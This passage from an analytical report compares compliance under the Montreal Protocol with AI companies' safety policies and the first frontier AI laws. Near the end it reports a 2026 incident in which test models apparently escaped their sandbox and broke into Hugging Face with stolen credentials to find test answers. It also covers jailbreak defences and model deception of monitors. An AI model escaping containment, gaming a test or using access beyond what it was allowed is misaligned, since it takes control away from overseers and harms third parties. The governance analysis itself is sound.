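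Inspectors in Shandong had found a larger breach in 2015, when they established that a single company had made about 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 between November 2011 and October 2012, according to Caixin. Local officials therefore had evidence of the breach three years before the other members of the treaty took up the problem.

### Why companies went back to CFC-11

CFC-11 had been banned for years when foam makers returned to it. EIA suggested that two other rules had made it attractive again. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings, and from 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the usual replacement for CFC-11 in foam. The price of HCFC-141b rose. If EIA is right, the treaty's limits on HCFCs made it more profitable to violate the ban on CFC-11.

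The savings for any one company were modest. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) reported that CFC-11 was about $150 a tonne cheaper than the legal substitute, and that some companies kept the substitute on hand just to show inspectors. A company using 100 tonnes a year would have saved about $15,000 annually.

In its 2018 campaign, the Chinese government inspected 1,172 companies and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $34,000 each. With no other penalty, a fine of that size would have deterred the company in this example only if its chance of getting caught in a given year were above 44 percent. The real chance must have been far lower before the campaign, because the foam industry consists of many small firms and an inspector has to test the liquid ingredients to find CFC-11. Yang adds that regulators had not expected the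 chemical to come back and lacked the equipment, procedures and penalties to deal with it.

### The fall after 2018

Emissions then dropped quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (China) or 2014–2018 (world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

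In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) attributed the fall mainly to stronger enforcement after 2017 in China and elsewhere. China ran two national inspection campaigns and gave its provinces portable detectors. It also stationed officials at all 16 plants whose by-products included carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. This resembles the equipment rules for tankers, because inspectors can watch 16 large plants more easily than thousands of small foam makers.

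Exposure may not explain all of the decline. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which CFC-11 factories also release, fell in eastern China one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Production there was probably shrinking in 2017 and early 2018, before the first scientific paper came out. China's general campaign of environmental inspections may have contributed, since staff at one Hebei factory told EIA they hid their materials when they heard inspectors were coming.

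The other members never formally blamed China or penalised it, but they had some influence over it. At the July 2018 meeting, Japan said it might struggle to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at the same level if countries that received money from the fund were still making CFC-11. The fund's executive committee considered China's monitoring and enforcement the following year.

Montzka and colleagues estimate that the illegal production left between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products, which will leak for many years even though that production has stopped. They expect the damage to the ozone layer to be small if production stays low.

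### Early trouble and a late breach

| Case | Rule in force | First serious breach | Discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC smuggling | January 1989 | Early 1990s | By January 1995 | November 1999 |
| Russia's missed deadline | January 1996 | January 1996 | 1995, reported by Russia | End of 2000 |
| CFC-11 in China | January 2010 | By November 2011 | 2015 by local inspectors, May 2018 by scientists | 2018–2019 |

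The events of the 1990s fit the claim that a regime is weakest when it is new. Smugglers exploited gaps that licensing later narrowed, and five governments missed a deadline within a few years of accepting it. The return of CFC-11 fits less well because it began almost 23 years after the treaty took effect. The ban was still new in developing countries, where it had applied for less than two years, but China had decades of experience with the treaty, a licensing system and plenty of outside money.

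Changes in the gain from cheating better explain when the banned chemical returned. The substitute's higher price gave foam makers more reason to break the rule, and past compliance had made inspectors less watchful. But the 2011 production in Shandong came before the new building standards, so rising prices can't explain how the cheating started.

CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, called the CFC-11 episode the "first known substantive violation" of the Montreal Protocol. If Russia's openly declared failure doesn't count, the treaty went 29 years without a known substantive violation. Montzka thought the treaty appeared to have passed a major test. A breach near a decisive capability would be a harder test, because in the CFC-11 case each company gained little and the damage built up slowly enough for governments to respond.

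It also helped that factories could not falsify the evidence. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could estimate total emissions without access to China or reports from anyone. Whaling inspectors had no comparable way to check. The treaty's own reporting system had missed the breach, and one member called it alarming that outsiders had found it.

### Gaps in the monitoring

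Measurements at 13 remote sites are enough to estimate global emissions but seldom show which country the emissions came from. Scientists never identified the sources of the rest of the CFC-11 increase. Few stations can detect regional emissions from Africa, South America and much of Asia, and even the two that detected the emissions from eastern China are poorly placed to measure emissions from western China.

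Members approved $400,000 in 2024 to assess possible sites for new stations, only an early step toward building and running them. China had planned to begin its own atmospheric monitoring in 2022, but in 2024 Yang still said it needed to develop a robust national network. By then, members were arguing over unexpected emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, and China was again a main suspect.

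## AI companies' own safety policies, 2023–2026

Scientists could find illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air on an island, but they have no comparable way to measure what an AI company's unreleased model can do, so most of the evidence comes from the company's own tests. Since 2023, about a dozen companies have published policies on what they will do if those tests reveal a dangerous ability. Each company can change its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it withdrew a promise to pause that it might soon have had to keep.

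### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these policies rely on *if-then commitments*. If a model reaches capability X, the company must have safeguard Y in place or delay the model. X might be the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Y might include filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

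People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a rule that applies only if it does, because those who expect no danger expect the rule never to take effect.

The commitment works only if the company's tests can detect X and the company can build Y. A company also gives up almost nothing by making the commitment while its models are weak. Keeping it requires sacrifices later, when the models are valuable and rivals are close behind, which is when the defection condition predicts the strongest temptation to defect.

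Anthropic introduced the idea in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected that no single company could implement some of the higher safeguards. It had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models needed those safeguards.

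### The Seoul deadline

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself.

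Some companies missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit and did not finish it until August 2025. In early 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counted 12 companies with a framework, so at least four of the 16 that signed in Seoul still had none. Lack of capacity explains this less well than it explained late reports under the Montreal Protocol, since a company that can train an advanced model can also write a policy. Some signatories may have thought that none of their models was dangerous enough to need one.

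### What the first policy achieved

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of these policies. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He is not a neutral source, since he is married to the company's president, but he has given an insider's account of how the old policy worked.

Karnofsky's best example of success is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. ASL-3 required the company to make it hard for users to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content. Other staff then had to fit these into the product, keep them cheap to run, and deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Companies that resold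 Anthropic's models had to run the classifiers too. Karnofsky thinks that without a written requirement, only some teams would have made this a priority, leaving the defences weak. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its new model was low, although it had no proof that the model was dangerous. The company thus accepted a burden under a rule that nobody could force it to follow.

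That same month, Anthropic also made the rule easier to meet. From 14 May, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model weights. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak than through a theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft. That may be true, but the company was judging its own compliance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

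Anthropic (2026) lists several smaller lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic found these itself and judged that they posed minimal risk.

### The wrong incentives

Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the higher safety levels to require protecting model weights from government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND had described the top level of its security scale as "currently not possible".

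Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would therefore have been extremely burdensome for Anthropic, and its own staff decided whether to declare it. Karnofsky says this created "the wrong incentives", because the people assessing a model had to keep arguing either that it fell short of the threshold or that the existing safeguards were good enough. He thinks the policy made it harder to assess risks honestly, though he doesn't accuse anyone of falsifying a result.

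Ambiguous test results left room for such arguments. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available.

The tests for AI that could automate AI research had similar problems. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that showing a model was below the lower of its two thresholds was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, and two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

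Russia and four other countries reported their own missed deadlines under the Montreal Protocol because doing so could bring them aid, but an honest report under Anthropic's old policy could lead to a ruinous delay for the company. Suppose a pause would do the company 60 units of harm, and the embarrassment of having misjudged a test would do 100. The company is then better off calling the test inconclusive unless outsiders have more than a 60 percent chance of proving it wrong, and their chance is far lower than that while the science of testing is this uncertain.

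Karnofsky also argues that a rigid promise can bind a company to the wrong action, because the company writes it before knowing what the danger will look like. Staff might spend years protecting model weights from spies when a broader defence against ordinary threats would have reduced the risk more. A compulsory pause might also begin before Anthropic could persuade anyone else that the danger was real. He expects the company would then look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity whatever Anthropic did, so he doesn't consider the situation a prisoner's dilemma. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable.

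This argument could excuse a company from almost any burdensome promise, because a company near a dangerous threshold will usually have rivals and uncertain evidence. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could sometimes be right, and says he has written down the circumstances that would call for one. But that document is private, so outsiders can't hold the company to it.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

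| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Pause training or release | No general duty to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Expected at higher safety levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | One threshold, at about the old higher level, leading to a list of security and monitoring projects |
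| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
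2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's first promise stops applying if a competitor catches up, and its second stops applying if any competitor is careless. Neither therefore covers a close race with one careless rival, which is probably when Anthropic would be most tempted to skip a pause. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and warns that it will often know too little about its rivals to be sure which situation it is in. Karnofsky describes these promises as a signal of the company's intentions rather than an ambitious attempt to solve the coordination problem.

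In April 2026 Anthropic added to its safety policy that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July the policy said that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Employees who want a pause can quote that sentence, but it doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

The new reports are subject to stronger rules. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its rivals would anyway, it must say so in the report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve that report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information an outside researcher would need. Since April the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

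In July, by contrast, Anthropic narrowed access to its complete reports. It had promised to show them to all staff with regular security clearance, but it now promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest. It said that some of the information was too sensitive to circulate widely. The change also means that fewer people could notice a misleading omission.

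Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred that it back away from that commitment openly rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some unreleased models that the company uses internally. But they feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

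Anthropic has met some of its safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match or beat everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals motivate staff, but the goal did not require Anthropic to delay a model.

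### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Many people thought Anthropic had committed to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company's own words gave them good reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. When someone complained in an online discussion that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it.

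Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's safety policy would bind it even if it was later tempted to break its commitments. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. In thezvi's account, Habryka argues that these assurances benefited the employees, because people worried about AI became more willing to accept that they worked there. Others made career decisions based on the promise.

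Anthropic's defenders reply that it always reserved the right to revise the policy. They can also point to its *escape clauses*, written conditions under which a party may stop following its own commitment. METR's 2023 outline for such policies suggested including one in case less careful companies rushed ahead. A company using such a clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had consistently described the policies as less binding than other employees did.

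Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company broadened this exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Even then, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

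Anthropic did not use either clause. When it announced version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while others moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It therefore removed the rule before meeting the conditions for an exception. This is the best argument that it broke a promise, even though it had the formal right to change the text.

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old rule regardless of the consequences. Habryka called the policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. thezvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance rather than on the day it wanted to release a dangerous model. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how much governments would do by 2026, but argued that the new transparency commitments still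 mattered to some extent.

Anthropic's stated motive was fear of falling behind, not a desire to extend its lead. Rivals with the same fear will find its next promise to hold back less reassuring.

### What other companies' policies allow

Other companies have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

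In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards do little good unless everyone adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. In its Frontier AI Framework of the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it.

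OpenAI's version of the clause would do the most to prevent a race to the bottom, because OpenAI's safeguards would have to stay stronger than a rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 and the rival's rated 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 but not to 3. Two companies following this rule could not keep undercutting each other. But one developer with no safeguards could still lead every company with such a clause to relax its safeguards.

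### Checking the pledges from outside

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content, and nine more joined later. In 2025 Wang and co-authors tried to measure whether all 16 had kept their commitments by scoring them on 30 indicators. The average score was about 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

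These figures measure only what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and a company could score well by publishing a good description of its security and then ignoring it. The zeros mean only that the public had no evidence of whether those 11 companies guarded their weights. The study also predates the laws that now require some developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

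The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition drew attention to weakened pledges. An insurer and the NRC backed INPO's grades for nuclear plants, but an AI company that ignores the index risks mainly bad publicity.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November, less than nine months after version 3.0, that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one concerns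 a single model and the other concerns the speed of the company's research.

By then Anthropic had revised the definition twice since February. It now required that AI capabilities would improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. It also required Anthropic to expect further acceleration. Under the July revision, a steady pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

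After seeing a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the speed-up. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. After reading her colleagues' report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed it, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

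METR's review is better evidence than self-reporting, but it depended on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, although METR could disclose any removals and whether they affected the findings. Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models, among other material, so outsiders can't check the main basis for its November decision.

Reaching this threshold would probably have forced Anthropic to choose between a long pause and its escape clause under the old policy. The new policy instead requires it to work on a list of projects, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for sabotage or theft. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. It did postpone training its next model that month, which Amodei called proactive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic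 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

| Case | Rule in force | First serious breach | Discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | September 2023 | None known; withdrawn in February 2026 | Announced by Anthropic | Risk Reports and some outside review from 2026, but no general duty to pause |
| Seoul promise to publish frameworks | Deadline of February 2025 | February 2025 | Immediate, since the frameworks were public | Partial; xAI finished in August 2025 |

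The record in the first row looks better than that of the Soviet whalers or the UCSF laboratory, which broke their rules and hid it. But Anthropic, unlike them, could simply rewrite its rules. During the 29 months that its commitment to pause lasted, there was no known serious breach, but the company also never declared that it had reached a point that required it to pause.

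## The first frontier AI laws, from publication to enforcement

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the companies it covers to follow a published safety framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law didn't prevent this because each company writes its own framework, and Anthropic had written a separate one to comply with the law. New York, Illinois and the European Union have also enacted their own rules.

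### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The fines and most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would therefore face no penalty under this part of the law.

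SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. A large developer has four main duties:

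1. It must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights, among other subjects.
2. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outsiders played in them.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.
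4. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three involve harm: a theft of model weights that causes death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

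The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. But the state relies on the companies for most of its evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. A company with poor monitoring also has less to report, because the 15-day reporting period begins only when it discovers an incident.

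### A million dollars against a company's revenue

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company just big enough to count as large takes in that much revenue in about 17 and a half hours. In 2026, Gallagher reported in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

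Suppose a company of that size could raise one week's revenue by 1 percent by releasing a model before finishing a test that its framework required. The gain, G in the defection condition, would be about $3.8 million. Even if the state were certain to detect the breach, a single maximum penalty would be smaller than the gain. With a one-in-five chance of detection, a court would have to find at least 20 separate violations for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. That might be possible, since the law doesn't explain how to count violations, but no court has yet had to decide.

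Compliance therefore depends heavily on V, which here includes the trust of customers and staff and the hope of avoiding a stricter law. These could easily be worth more than $3.8 million to a large company, so ordinary compliance with SB 53 is unsurprising. They are less likely to secure compliance when an early release is worth billions. A company may also care less about California's goodwill if it expects the federal government to override the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

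Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill with much larger penalties, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed bill tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model, with a maximum of 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million.

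### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, subject to an amendment that brought it closer to California's law (IAPP, *The new frontier*). Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has happened. New York's regulators can also write detailed rules, whereas California's agencies are mostly limited to recommending that the legislature update the law's definitions (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

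Illinois followed in July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it was the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers' compliance. Legislators had removed compulsory outside assessment from the California and New York bills. The Illinois whistleblower rules and disclosures to the state take effect on 1 January 2027, and the safety frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

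The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had to document them, and those with the most capable models have also had to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to a framework much like those in the American laws.

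The Act gave the European Commission the power to fine these companies from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Suppliers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would have postponed other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not this power. F was therefore zero by design for the first year, although companies knew when that would change.

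| Law | Enacted | Independent audits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Optional | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Optional | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Not required by the Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

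Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois penalties, which only that state's attorney general can seek. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. Even a 1 percent chance of paying that would mean an expected fine of $6 million, more than the $3.8 million in the example. A regulator is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence, but the Commission can at least impose a fine that a large developer would notice.

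### The first alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high", a level none of its models had reached before. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. Its main evidence was OpenAI's own safety report, in which the company said it was activating the associated safeguards but also conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

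OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered the safeguards necessary only when a model with high cyber risk could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test and was relying on proxies. The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's highest scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, thezvi and the commentator Steven Adler all found the framework unambiguous.

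The critics have the stronger argument about procedure, because OpenAI could have clarified its framework before the release but instead explained its interpretation in a report published with the model. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what the framework meant, which only a court can settle. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

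The Midas Project's complaint about Google is harder to assess. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether it had published any.

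A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. Google later added that its further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean users had a frontier model for seven days while Google cited an evaluation of its predecessor.

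The timing suggests but doesn't prove that Google changed the model, because letting the same model think for longer can also raise its score. If Google did run more tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model but failed to publish a summary on time. SB 53 requires that summary only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and it leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough. No authority has publicly responded to the complaint.

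Gallagher also cites xAI, whose August 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time and said the limit did not apply to coding models. The release came four months before SB 53 took effect, so it is evidence of how companies interpret their own rules but not of a breach of the law.

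By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53, and no court had ruled on whether a company had broken it.

### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious known incident of the law's first year seems to have fallen outside its reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to isolate them and reached the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials.

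Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes days later. None of these companies was known to have had a legal duty to tell the public, and even a report under SB 53 would have gone to the state confidentially.

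KQED reports that SB 53 covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's. KQED is probably right that the law doesn't cover what happened at OpenAI, but its account simplifies the law. The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. If the models deceived OpenAI's monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, they could have caused a reportable incident without hurting anyone. The state would have to prove both the deception and the material increase in risk, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence.

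In August, OpenAI itself called for a stricter rule. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. The rule would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so supporting it puts OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than adopting the practice alone would.

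California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation that month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that OpenAI received a subpoena on 29 September. The next day Bonta said his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had them under control. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when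 Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state. No court has yet tested either side's account.

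The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, and impose penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of having a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If he wins, the older laws will have backed up the new one, and OpenAI could lose much more than $1 million. But the state was able to bring this case because another company had noticed and announced the attack.

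| Case | Rule in force | First serious breach | Discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | None established; first alleged in February 2026 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
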